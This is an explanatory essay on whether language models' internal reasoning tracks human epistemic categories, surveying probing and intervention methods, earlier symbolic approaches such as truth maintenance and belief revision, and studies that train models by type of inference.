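# Whether language models' internal reasoning follows human epistemic categories

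## What are epistemic categories, and how could a model have them?

Epistemic categories are distinctions people draw about a person's relation to a claim, such as whether they know it or merely believe it, or about the quality of a step of reasoning, such as whether it is valid or merely plausible. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Nobody gives them a list of these categories, but they may form similar distinctions. Researchers can test this by reading and altering a model's internal state.

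Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, experimented with sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answered "blue" when asked about Anna's opinion and "red" when asked about the cup. A person who reads the sentence draws several distinctions almost without noticing. They separate Anna's false claim about the cup from the narrator's true one, and they recognize that Anna believes the cup is blue but cannot know it, since it isn't. The sentence also leaves open whether Anna has good grounds for her belief. Her mistake is reasonable if she watched Ben paint the cup blue and left before someone repainted it, but not if she guessed.

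### The categories

A claim is true if it describes the world correctly, whether or not anyone can tell. If a coin landed heads, the claim that it landed heads is true even if nobody looked.

Believing, doubting, hoping and fearing are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim, or proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo believing that the earth moves and Pia hoping that it will rain. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this difference matters for machines, because a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, even though both states involve the same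 claim.

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Philosophers dispute whether any state of a language model counts as a belief, and some doubt that attitudes such as belief are the right unit of analysis even for people. Researchers can still use the word operationally, for an internal state that shapes a model's outputs roughly as a belief would. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.25 gives it a one in four chance. High credence is not quite the same as outright belief, because a spectator may consider the home team the clear favourite without believing outright that it will win.

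Knowledge takes more than belief. On the analysis that most twentieth-century discussion started from, a person S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition, justification, is meant to exclude luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know it would. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, while reliabilists hold that it is justified when the process that produced it mostly yields truths. A language model could have a reliable process for naming capital cities without having anything that looks like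 evidence about them, so whether it meets the third condition may depend on which view is right.

A person can also have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. The same encyclopedia entry describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. A model might likewise be given a document that supports its answer but produce the answer for an unrelated reason.

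The three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagined two applicants for the same job, Smith and Jones. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. So Smith has a justified true belief, but not knowledge. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find water under a rock. Epistemologists have proposed many repairs since 1963, but none is widely accepted.

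Most philosophers agree that knowledge requires at least true belief, and some think true belief is enough in an everyday sense of "know". A teacher who wants to know how many students know the capital of Austria may just count the ones who answer "Vienna". Much of what AI researchers call a model's knowledge is knowledge in something close to this everyday sense. A test that only counts correct answers would also count Smith's belief as knowledge.

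Other categories apply to steps of reasoning. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines. Each statement is absurd, but the argument is valid. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true. For example, all popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so he is a pope. These statements were all true when he lived there, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who aren't popes can live there too. Plausibility is how likely a statement seems given background knowledge, regardless of the argument it appears in. Pairs like these, in which one argument is valid but implausible and the other is plausible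 but invalid, are useful for testing both people and models.

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from cases or relies on observed frequencies. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and Louise is one of them, she very probably speaks both. Abduction infers the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) opens with an example in which you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship in a terrible row, hear that someone saw them jogging together, and conclude that they have made up. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion in either example. New information can also undo an abductive conclusion, such as the news that Tim and Harry are former business partners with money matters left to discuss, whereas no extra premise can undo a valid deduction.

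### How a language model computes

Almost all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a standard account of how these work. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer a component called attention carries information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "cup" can come to hold something about Anna. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position on its own; a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there. Both components add their output to the vector that is already in place. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h at layer ℓ is

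h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

These vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what attention and the feed-forward networks do, so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that came next in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train the model further on what counts as a good answer. The original text doesn't need labels showing which sentences state facts and which report opinions. But after Anna's story, "Anna thinks the cup is" should continue with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". A model that predicts both correctly must have learned some difference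 between the two cases.

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations change with every input. Chalmers connects this difference to one that philosophers of mind draw between standing beliefs and judgments that are active at a given moment. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep, and a standing belief like this would have to be stored in a network's weights. An active judgment would show up in the activations.

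Many recent models also write out their reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Like all output tokens, this text feeds back into the computation. It often improves the answer, but it is not a transcript of the computation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a small maze drawn in text, with a key to collect and a locked door. They cut its written reasoning off at many points and forced it to name a move immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the text. For 753 decisions, they could also find where the model committed to a move in writing. In all but a handful of these, its preferred move had stopped changing earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

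### Tools for looking inside

The simplest instrument is the linear probe. A researcher collects activation vectors for many sentences, labels each sentence (say, true or false), and fits

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the activation vector, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With h = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 and p comes to about 0.73. The weights w pick out a direction in the space of activations. If true and false sentences separate along it, researchers speak of a truth direction.

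Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the model. They can also check for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, since the model may hold the information in a form that a straight line cannot separate.

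Steering changes activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv,

where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the push. The vector v can be a probe's w, or the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a contrasting set. If adding a "true" direction makes a model accept false statements, that direction has some causal influence on the answer. But Barez and colleagues warn that steering is brittle: a direction found on one task may fail on another, and one push can disturb several features at once. Researchers can also delete a direction, by subtracting from h its component along w, and watch what breaks. If nothing breaks, the model may simply hold a second copy elsewhere.

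An interchange intervention is more exact. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result at some location, and then adds the third. Researchers can test this by running the network on (4, 5, 6), copying the activation at that location, and pasting it into a run on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6. If the hypothesis is right, the stored 3 becomes a 9 and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Damage to the network would be unlikely to produce 12, let alone the right number for every other pair of inputs. In language models, researchers often swap only a few directions within a vector, and they search for the ones that work best. They need to limit this search, because with a flexible enough mapping between hypothesis and network, even a randomly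 initialised network can appear to confirm the hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, without anyone specifying the properties in advance. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at a time. One entry responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge.

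### Four senses of "following" a category

The claim that a model distinguishes belief from fact, or validity from plausibility, can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last.

- Behavioural: the model answers as if it drew the distinction.
- Decodable: a probe can read the distinction from the model's activations.
- Used: the model's answers depend on that internal difference, so that changing it changes them in the way the distinction predicts.
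- General: the same internal difference does this work across topics and wordings.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence because a model can produce the right answers with a shortcut. If every story about Anna ended with the real colour, a model that repeated the last colour mentioned would answer every question about reality correctly. The claims are ordered by strength, but a model need not satisfy the weaker ones first, since a distinction can be decodable in a model whose answers ignore it.

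Claims based on decodability are the easiest to overstate. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed that a model uses whatever a probe finds in it. Geiger and colleagues give a small counterexample. Their network takes three numbers i, j and k and has three internal units, holding i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly for every input, but the network doesn't use that unit, because its output weight is 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Replacing the first unit's value with the 9 from a run on (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6, whereas the hypothesis that the network computes i + j and then adds k predicts 12.

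Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that trained networks also incidentally encode properties they don't need for their task. When the researchers gave the models smaller internal representations, the probes got worse but accuracy on the task held steady. In the maze experiments, Okcu and colleagues edited internal states that their probes could read well, and the edits affected the agent's choice far less than pasting in written reasoning from another decision did. The probes therefore could not show whether the agent used those states. The edits' weak effect does not prove that it didn't, because an edit can also fail for other reasons, such as a backup copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

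The adding network also shows that a model can use a difference that isn't general. Suppose a researcher trains and tests a probe for i + j only on inputs where k is 0. The second unit, which holds i + j + k, passes perfectly, it drives the output, and an interchange on those inputs succeeds. But on the input (1, 2, 3), the probe gives 6 for 1 + 2. A truth probe trained and tested only on short affirmative sentences about cities could fail in the same way. It might be tracking how often "Paris" and "France" occur together, which the model may well use for its answers, and researchers wouldn't find out until they tested a sentence like "Paris is not in Japan".

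## What happened when theories of knowledge were built into earlier AI?

For decades, AI researchers wrote epistemic categories into their programs by hand. They chose what would count as a belief or a reason, and the program handled both by explicit rules. Researchers could read the code, rather than use a probe, to find out whether a program kept its beliefs separate from the reasons for them. The main theories behind this work were epistemic logic, truth maintenance, belief revision and defeasible reasoning.

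### Epistemic logic

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could be. A person knows that p if p is true in every world compatible with their information. Write K for "the agent knows that", and wRv if an agent in world w cannot rule out world v. Then

Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every v such that wRv.

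The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The yard contains a hen, which always clucks, and no dog. Dogs there never bark. A hen and a dog could each be present or absent, which makes four possibilities, and Zoe can rule out the two without a hen. The remaining two both contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

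Most of the debate concerns four axioms (the first shares its letter with the operator):

- K: K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). Someone who knows that p implies q, and knows p, also knows q.
- T: Kp → p. Whatever someone knows is true.
- 4: Kp → KKp. Someone who knows p knows that they know it.
- 5: ¬Kp → K¬Kp. Someone who doesn't know p knows that they don't.

Axiom K holds in every model of this kind. Whether the others hold depends on R, and they all do if R links exactly the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, as in Zoe's case. Philosophers broadly accept axiom T, which separates knowledge from belief. Hintikka rejected axiom 5, and Timothy Williamson has argued against axiom 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation.

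Combining the axioms can have implausible consequences. Suppose that axiom 5 holds, that people believe whatever they know, and that their beliefs are consistent. Someone who believes that they know p but doesn't know it would, by axiom 5, know that they don't know p. They would then also believe that they don't know p, which contradicts their first belief. So nobody in such a model can mistakenly believe that they know something, and the model can't represent Gettier's Smith, who took himself to know that Jones would get the job. If people also believe that they know whatever they believe, then knowledge and belief become the same thing.

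A more famous difficulty is logical omniscience, in which agents know everything that follows from what they know. Standard epistemic logic includes a rule that agents know every theorem. If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so agents know it, and by axiom K anyone who knows p also knows q. A person who knows the axioms of arithmetic would therefore know all their consequences. Hintikka saw the problem himself. One later response adds "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions the agent has failed to notice. Another, awareness logic, treats knowledge in the standard logic as implicit, and counts a claim as explicitly known only if the agent is also aware of it.

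Logical omniscience matters less if the agent is a computer in a network and the aim is to determine what its information rules out. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) assigns each processor a "view", such as the history of messages it has sent and received. A processor knows a fact if the fact is true at every point in every possible run of the system where the processor would have the same view.

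They applied this definition to the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but whichever attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but doesn't know whether the message arrived, so A waits for a confirmation. B knows that A is waiting, so B needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

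No number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Without any messages, they don't attack. Suppose that some plan does lead to an attack, and take the case where they attack after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. Since the generals only attack together, the other would attack too. They would then attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of the case with the fewest.

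A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that where messages can always fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. *Common knowledge revisited*, which they wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, explains that common knowledge is so demanding because this definition requires each participant to come to know infinitely many new facts.

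Theories of knowledge helped designers of distributed systems learn which goals to give up. Halpern and Moses identified weaker goals that real networks can reach, such as coordination within a fixed period. Moses and Tuttle's *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* gave a method for turning specifications of simultaneous tasks into fault-tolerant protocols that are optimal for every input and every pattern of faults. In 2026, the Halpern and Moses paper was still optional reading for *Lecture 9* of a University of Washington course on distributed systems.

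But the designers did the reasoning about knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that, under their definition, a processor can have knowledge without being aware of it or computing anything to obtain it. The designer also has to describe all the possible runs. And standard epistemic logic fixes the basic propositions at the outset, so if Zoe's model contains only hens and dogs, she can never begin to wonder about a fox.

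### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a module that stores a program's beliefs together with their justifications. Jon Doyle developed the idea at MIT in the late 1970s and published the standard account in 1979. The TMS labels each belief IN if the program currently has adequate support for it and OUT otherwise. A justification can require some beliefs to be IN and others to be OUT, which lets the program make assumptions when it has no contrary evidence.

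Suppose a zookeeper's program contains the fact that Pip is a bird. The program classifies birds as able to fly unless it has evidence that they are penguins, and it orders covered cages for animals that fly.

| Belief | Justification | At first | After news that Pip is a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pip is a bird | told by the keeper | IN | IN |
| Pip is a penguin | none at first, then told by the keeper | OUT | IN |
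| Pip can fly | "bird" is IN and "penguin" is OUT | IN | OUT |
| Pip needs a covered cage | "can fly" is IN | IN | OUT |

The news removes the support for "Pip can fly", so the system marks that belief OUT, then follows the recorded links and marks the belief about the cage OUT too. "Pip is a bird" stays IN. If the keeper then admits misreading a label, "penguin" goes OUT and the flying and cage beliefs come back IN, without the program deriving them again. Marking "Pip can fly" OUT does not commit the program to "Pip cannot fly", which would need a separate entry with its own justification.

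The same records help when a program runs into a contradiction. A program might plan a conference by choosing a time, then a room, then a menu, and then discover that the speaker is away at the chosen time. Ordinary backtracking undoes the latest choice first, so the program may try every menu and every room before it reconsiders the time. If it has recorded its justifications, it can go straight to the choice that caused the conflict. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) and reported a vast improvement over the traditional method.

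Doyle's system works with one set of assumptions at a time. *An assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) removed this restriction by labelling each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. The program can then compare hypotheses without retracting anything, which suits fault diagnosis.

Suppose an engineer is testing two devices connected in series, each of which should double its input. Assumption a is that the first device works, and assumption b is that the second does. The engineer feeds in 1. The system derives a middle value of 2, which depends on {a}, and an output of 4, which depends on {a, b}. But the engineer measures an output of 5. The system records {a, b} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, so at least one device is broken. The engineer then measures the middle value and gets 2. The prediction of 4 now depends on {b} alone, so {b}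 becomes a nogood, and the second device must be faulty.

The drawback is the number of combinations, since thirty devices give 2^30 sets of assumptions, just over a billion. The system discards inconsistent and redundant sets, but McAllester (1990) showed in *Truth Maintenance* that answering a single query can still take exponential time and memory. A simpler method passes true and false labels from one constraint to the next. It takes time proportional to the size of the problem when the constraints are in a suitable form, but it misses some valid conclusions. Given "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q", it never derives Q, because neither constraint is enough on its own to establish Q.

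Truth maintenance nonetheless has the best record of the four in working programs. McAllester lists fault diagnosis, simulation and search among its practical uses. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, find that most early systems for changing beliefs ran only on toy examples, but they name two that reached real use: DART, an expert system with a TMS-style design, and GDE, a diagnostic system built on de Kleer's method. Each applied to a narrow field that experts could describe in advance. *An Assumption-Based TMS* starts from an architecture in which a separate problem solver draws the inferences and the TMS records them, so if the problem solver has a bad rule, the TMS will record the resulting bad inferences too.

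### Belief revision

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked what any rational change of belief should look like, whatever program carries it out. Their theory is known as AGM, after their initials. It represents an agent by a set S of all the claims it believes, including everything that follows from them. Write Cn(X) for the logical consequences of X. Simply adding a claim a gives S + a = Cn(S ∪ {a}), which may be inconsistent. Revision, written S * a, has to make room for a. It obeys six basic postulates:

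1. Closure: S * a = Cn(S * a). The agent still believes everything that follows from its beliefs.
2. Success: a ∈ S * a. The agent accepts the new claim.
3. Inclusion: S * a ⊆ S + a. The agent adds only the new claim and what follows from it together with the old beliefs.
4. Vacuity: if ¬a ∉ S, then S + a ⊆ S * a. If the new claim doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent gives nothing up.
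5. Consistency: S * a is consistent unless a is itself a contradiction.
6. Extensionality: if a and b are logically equivalent, then S * a = S * b. The wording of the news makes no difference.

Almeida and Casals adapt an example in which an agent has three beliefs: John comes from Portugal, Pedro comes from Massaguassú, and John and Pedro are compatriots. Together these imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil.

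The standard method first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply the opposite of the news, then adds the news. This is written S * a = (S − ¬a) + a, where the minus sign stands for giving up a belief. If the agent works only with the three listed sentences and treats the geography as fixed, dropping any one of them is enough. It could conclude that the two men are not compatriots, that John is not from Portugal, or that Pedro is not from Massaguassú. All three results satisfy the postulates. To choose among them, the agent must rank how firmly it holds each belief, and if two options tie, it can keep only what they have in common. AGM describes how to use such a ranking but gives little guidance on where to get one.

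Unlike a TMS, AGM keeps no record of reasons. Suppose an agent believes that Pip can fly, infers that Pip needs a covered cage, and then learns that Pip cannot fly. The belief about the cage has lost its only support, but the postulates allow the agent to keep it because it doesn't contradict the new information. The recovery postulate, which governs giving up beliefs, has a similar fault. It requires that an agent who gives up a claim and later accepts it again gets back everything it lost. In Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and infers that she had a child. The reader gives up both beliefs on finding out that the book is fiction. A reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son, even though the only evidence for that was the fictional book.

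Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, adds that AGM covers only beliefs about the world, so an agent cannot use it to revise a belief about its own beliefs, such as "I was too sure of that". The success postulate also forces the agent to accept whatever it hears last, however unreliable the source. Many later theories drop that postulate.

AGM gave researchers a common standard for judging systems, and it has guided methods for repairing ontologies, the formal vocabularies behind some large databases. It is harder to implement, since its closed sets are infinite and programs have to work with finite lists of sentences instead. Even with finite lists, Almeida and Casals report, revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Writing four decades after the original paper, they still describe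 putting belief revision into real-world agents as the next step.

### Defeasible reasoning

AGM describes how to revise beliefs when new information accepted as true contradicts an old belief. Much everyday reasoning instead involves drawing conclusions that we would withdraw if we learned more, such as the conclusion that Tim and Harry had made up. Classical logic doesn't support such conclusions because it covers only valid deduction. According to the encyclopedia article *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, systematic formal work on this kind of reasoning began around 1980, influenced by the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

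Raymond Reiter's default logic, from that year, adds rules of the form

α : β / γ

In Reiter's default logic, the rule "α : β / γ" means that an agent that believes α may conclude γ if β is consistent with everything it believes. For example, "Pip is a bird : Pip can fly / Pip can fly" lets an agent that believes Pip is a bird conclude that Pip can fly, until it learns something that implies otherwise. Defaults can also conflict. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, an agent reasoning about a Republican Quaker can reach two coherent sets of beliefs, which Reiter called extensions. The logic doesn't rank one above the other, so the agent can pick one or accept only what both contain.

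Checking whether a claim is consistent with a set of others takes a lot of computation, and no algorithm can do it in every case if the language has general statements about "all" and "some". A program therefore has to limit its language or draw conclusions before it has finished checking them.

The philosopher John Pollock took the second route with OSCAR, a program he developed from the 1980s onwards to implement his own theory of justification. OSCAR built arguments out of reasons, each of which supported its conclusion only until a defeater was found. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater: a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case.

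Suppose a vase looks red. Its maker's statement that it is white would rebut the conclusion that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it would instead undercut the conclusion. The lamp makes the vase's appearance a poor guide to its color, but it is not evidence that the vase isn't red, since red vases also look red under red light. The default rule "it looks red : it is red / it is red" would still yield the conclusion, because "it is red" remains consistent with everything the agent knows. To prevent this, someone would have to write an exception for red lamps into the rule.

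OSCAR stored its arguments as a graph, with links from premises to conclusions and from defeaters to the steps they attacked. If the observer learned that the lamp had been switched off, this defeated the defeater and restored the conclusion that the vase was red. When two equally strong arguments rebutted each other, OSCAR accepted neither conclusion. Pollock used the program on problems in perception, planning and reasoning about change, but it remained a research system. He had to write its general rules himself, including those for what counts as a reason and what undercuts it.

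All four imports depended on people to supply the content. None of these systems could work out that Pip is a penguin from the English sentence "Pip is an emperor who spent the winter on the Antarctic ice." Someone first had to translate the sentence into the program's notation and add rules about emperors and ice. Language models don't need this translation, but they lack a field where a programmer can look up the reason for a belief.

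### Did any system implement justified true belief?

None of the four had all the parts of justified true belief, although each had some. Epistemic logic has the truth condition, in axiom T, and usually adds that people believe what they know, but nothing in it corresponds to a reason. Its standard for knowledge is also stricter than justified true belief, since the agent's information has to exclude every possibility of error. Smith's evidence didn't exclude the possibility that Jones would be turned down, so by this standard Smith never knew that Jones would get the job, and the Gettier problem doesn't arise. But this standard also rules out ordinary, fallible knowledge. Zoe knows that there is a hen only because the modeller left out the possible world in which the clucking comes from a loudspeaker.

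Halpern and Moses also give a looser definition of knowledge, closer to true belief. It assigns each processor a set of facts that the processor "believes", and this set may depend only on the processor's history. These beliefs count as knowledge if they are true at every point of every run, whether or not the processor has grounds for them.

Despite its name, truth maintenance tracks belief and justification but not truth. The zookeeper's program keeps "Pip is a penguin" among its beliefs until someone corrects the keeper's mistake. Truth maintenance also has a thin notion of justification, since it accepts any reason the problem solver records, even a horoscope. OSCAR had a much richer notion, with standards for when a reason stops being good enough, and it comes closest to a working model of justified belief. Sergei Artemov's justification logic has formulas for "t is a reason for p" and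 can include an axiom that if t is a reason for p, then p is true. This combines reasons with truth, but it is a logic of knowledge rather than a program that forms beliefs about the world.

The truth condition is hard to build into any program, because a program can check whether its belief about Pip is true only by gathering more evidence and forming more beliefs. An outside observer who knows the facts can apply the condition, for instance by running a TMS in a simulated world and counting as knowledge every belief that is both IN and true.

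The observer would then face Gettier's problem. Smith's belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket would be IN, supported by two recorded reasons, and true, so the observer would count it as knowledge. When Smith learned that Jones had been turned down, the belief would go OUT, though it had been true all along.

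## What have language models gained from philosophers' taxonomies?

Language models learn to reason from text and practice, without anyone writing rules of inference for them. But researchers have tried using philosophers' taxonomies to design training tasks, to teach models to set out their reasoning under a taxonomy's headings, and to check models' output against formal rules with a separate program. Some also want to add a component that tracks how well supported a model's claims are.

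### Training by type of inference

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided inference into deduction, induction and abduction. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, turned this division into a training scheme. They describe each type as a relation between a hypothesis H, rules R and an observation O, in which the reasoner has two and infers the third:

- Deduction: H + R → O
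- Induction: H + O → R
- Abduction: O + R → H

For each type, a program generates puzzles and marks the answers. In the deduction puzzles, the model receives a set of logical formulas and must find a way to make them all true, or report that there is none. In the induction puzzles, it fills a gap in a number sequence. In 3, 5, 10, 7, 9, 18, for example, the operations +2, ×2 and −3 repeat, so the next number is 15. In the abduction puzzles, it receives some facts, linked if-then rules and a goal, and works backwards from the goal to the facts that would establish it.

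They trained three copies of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each on one type of puzzle. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each puzzle several times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. They then merged the copies by blending their weights in the proportions that had performed best, which were 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction, so the merged model is mostly the deduction specialist. They did this at two sizes, 7 billion weights (7B) and 32 billion (32B), and tested both on seven benchmarks: five in mathematics, one in coding and one in science. The table gives the average scores.

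| Model | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Deduction specialist | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Induction specialist | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Abduction specialist | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| Merged | 37.8 | 48.1 |
| Original, then mathematics training | 37.8 | 47.4 |
| Merged, then mathematics training | 39.0 | 48.8 |

Practice on artificial puzzles improved scores on tests that look nothing like them, but it is much less clear that Peirce's division contributed. At 32B, the merged model did no better than the deduction specialist alone. At 7B, the original model with ordinary mathematics training did as well as the merged model. The merged model did better still when it was also trained on mathematics, but that gave it more training in total.

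The paper's headline gain of over 10 per cent comes from a more generous measure, which counts a mathematics problem as solved if any of the three specialists solves it. The specialists therefore get three chances at each problem, while the original model had only one.

Crediting the taxonomy would require a control that gave the same model the same amount of practice on checkable puzzles chosen without regard to the triad. Hu and colleagues did not run one, but related work suggests that it might do well. *ReSyn* (2026) trained the same 7B model on automatically generated tasks marked by programs and also found gains in mathematics. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) report that training on logic puzzles transfers to mathematics.

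Another worry is that Qwen models may have seen some of the test questions before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on a close relative, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, one of the seven tests Hu and colleagues used, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model could also reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the benchmark when given the first 60 per cent of each problem, while a Llama model of similar size managed 3.8 per cent. But Hu and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-trained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found only marginal gains for the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the objection has less force here.

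The puzzles also fit their labels poorly. In the deduction puzzle, the model is given the rules and the requirement that they all be true, and must find the assignment that satisfies it. In the scheme above, this is abduction (O + R → H). In the abduction puzzle, the model must determine whether a goal can be reached from known facts by known rules. If it can, the goal follows deductively from the facts, whichever end the search starts from. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, reused these puzzles and noticed that the stored answers for abduction recorded only whether the goals were reachable, so a model could do adequately by checking whether the goals appeared in the rules.

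Cao and colleagues rewrote the abduction puzzles and trained models on each type separately, using worked solutions from larger models. On five realistic tests, the best averages for Qwen3-8B were 70.1 after deduction training, 69.5 after induction, 69.3 after abduction and 69.0 after a mixture of all three. These differences are small. The gap was wider on detective stories, where abduction training gave the worst score (38.6) and deduction training the best (44.5), even though working out who committed a crime is a textbook case of abduction. If the taxonomy divided skills the way training does, abduction training should have helped most there. But the study used only one kind of puzzle for each type of reasoning, so the choice of puzzle may explain the result.

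In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) ran a control, but only for abduction. They trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, on abductive tasks such as choosing the likelier cause of an event. They also trained fresh copies on a similar number of deductive and general reasoning problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the abductive tasks raised the models' average scores on 11 new tests by 5.9 and 3.8 points, while the general mixture lowered them by 0.8 and 1.7.

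Seven of the 11 tests were abductive or close to it, which favours the abductive training. But on the other four, which cover skills such as keeping track of objects through a long story, the general mixture also lowered scores, by about 2.7 and 3.9 points on average, while the abductive tasks raised them by about 4.5 and 1.2. The general mixture may therefore have been poor training material, which would make it a weak control.

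Another experiment by Salimi and colleagues is stronger evidence that philosophy helped. They added two rewards taken from the definition of abduction, one for accounting for all the evidence and one for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse. A separate language model did the grading. These rewards added a further 2.2 and 3.5 points. The developers used a philosophical account of good reasoning to decide what to reward, and this made the models more accurate. It would be useful to know whether rewarding some other virtue, such as checking one's work, would have done the same.

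Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found almost the opposite for abduction. They trained a tiny model of 107 million weights from scratch in an artificial world of people, objects and family ties, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. When they used reinforcement learning on deduction, induction and analogy, the gains on problems outside the trained range of difficulty were 50 to 70 per cent as large as those inside it. For abduction, performance outside that range fell below its starting level.

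The difference in model size may explain some of this, but the tasks also differ. Zhu and colleagues use "abduction" to mean reconstructing a missing event from the states before and after it, often over several steps. Salimi and colleagues use it to cover both choosing plausible causes and inferring a rule from examples, which Hu and colleagues class as induction. A result about "abduction" in one of these studies may therefore not apply to another.

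### Training on an epistemological method

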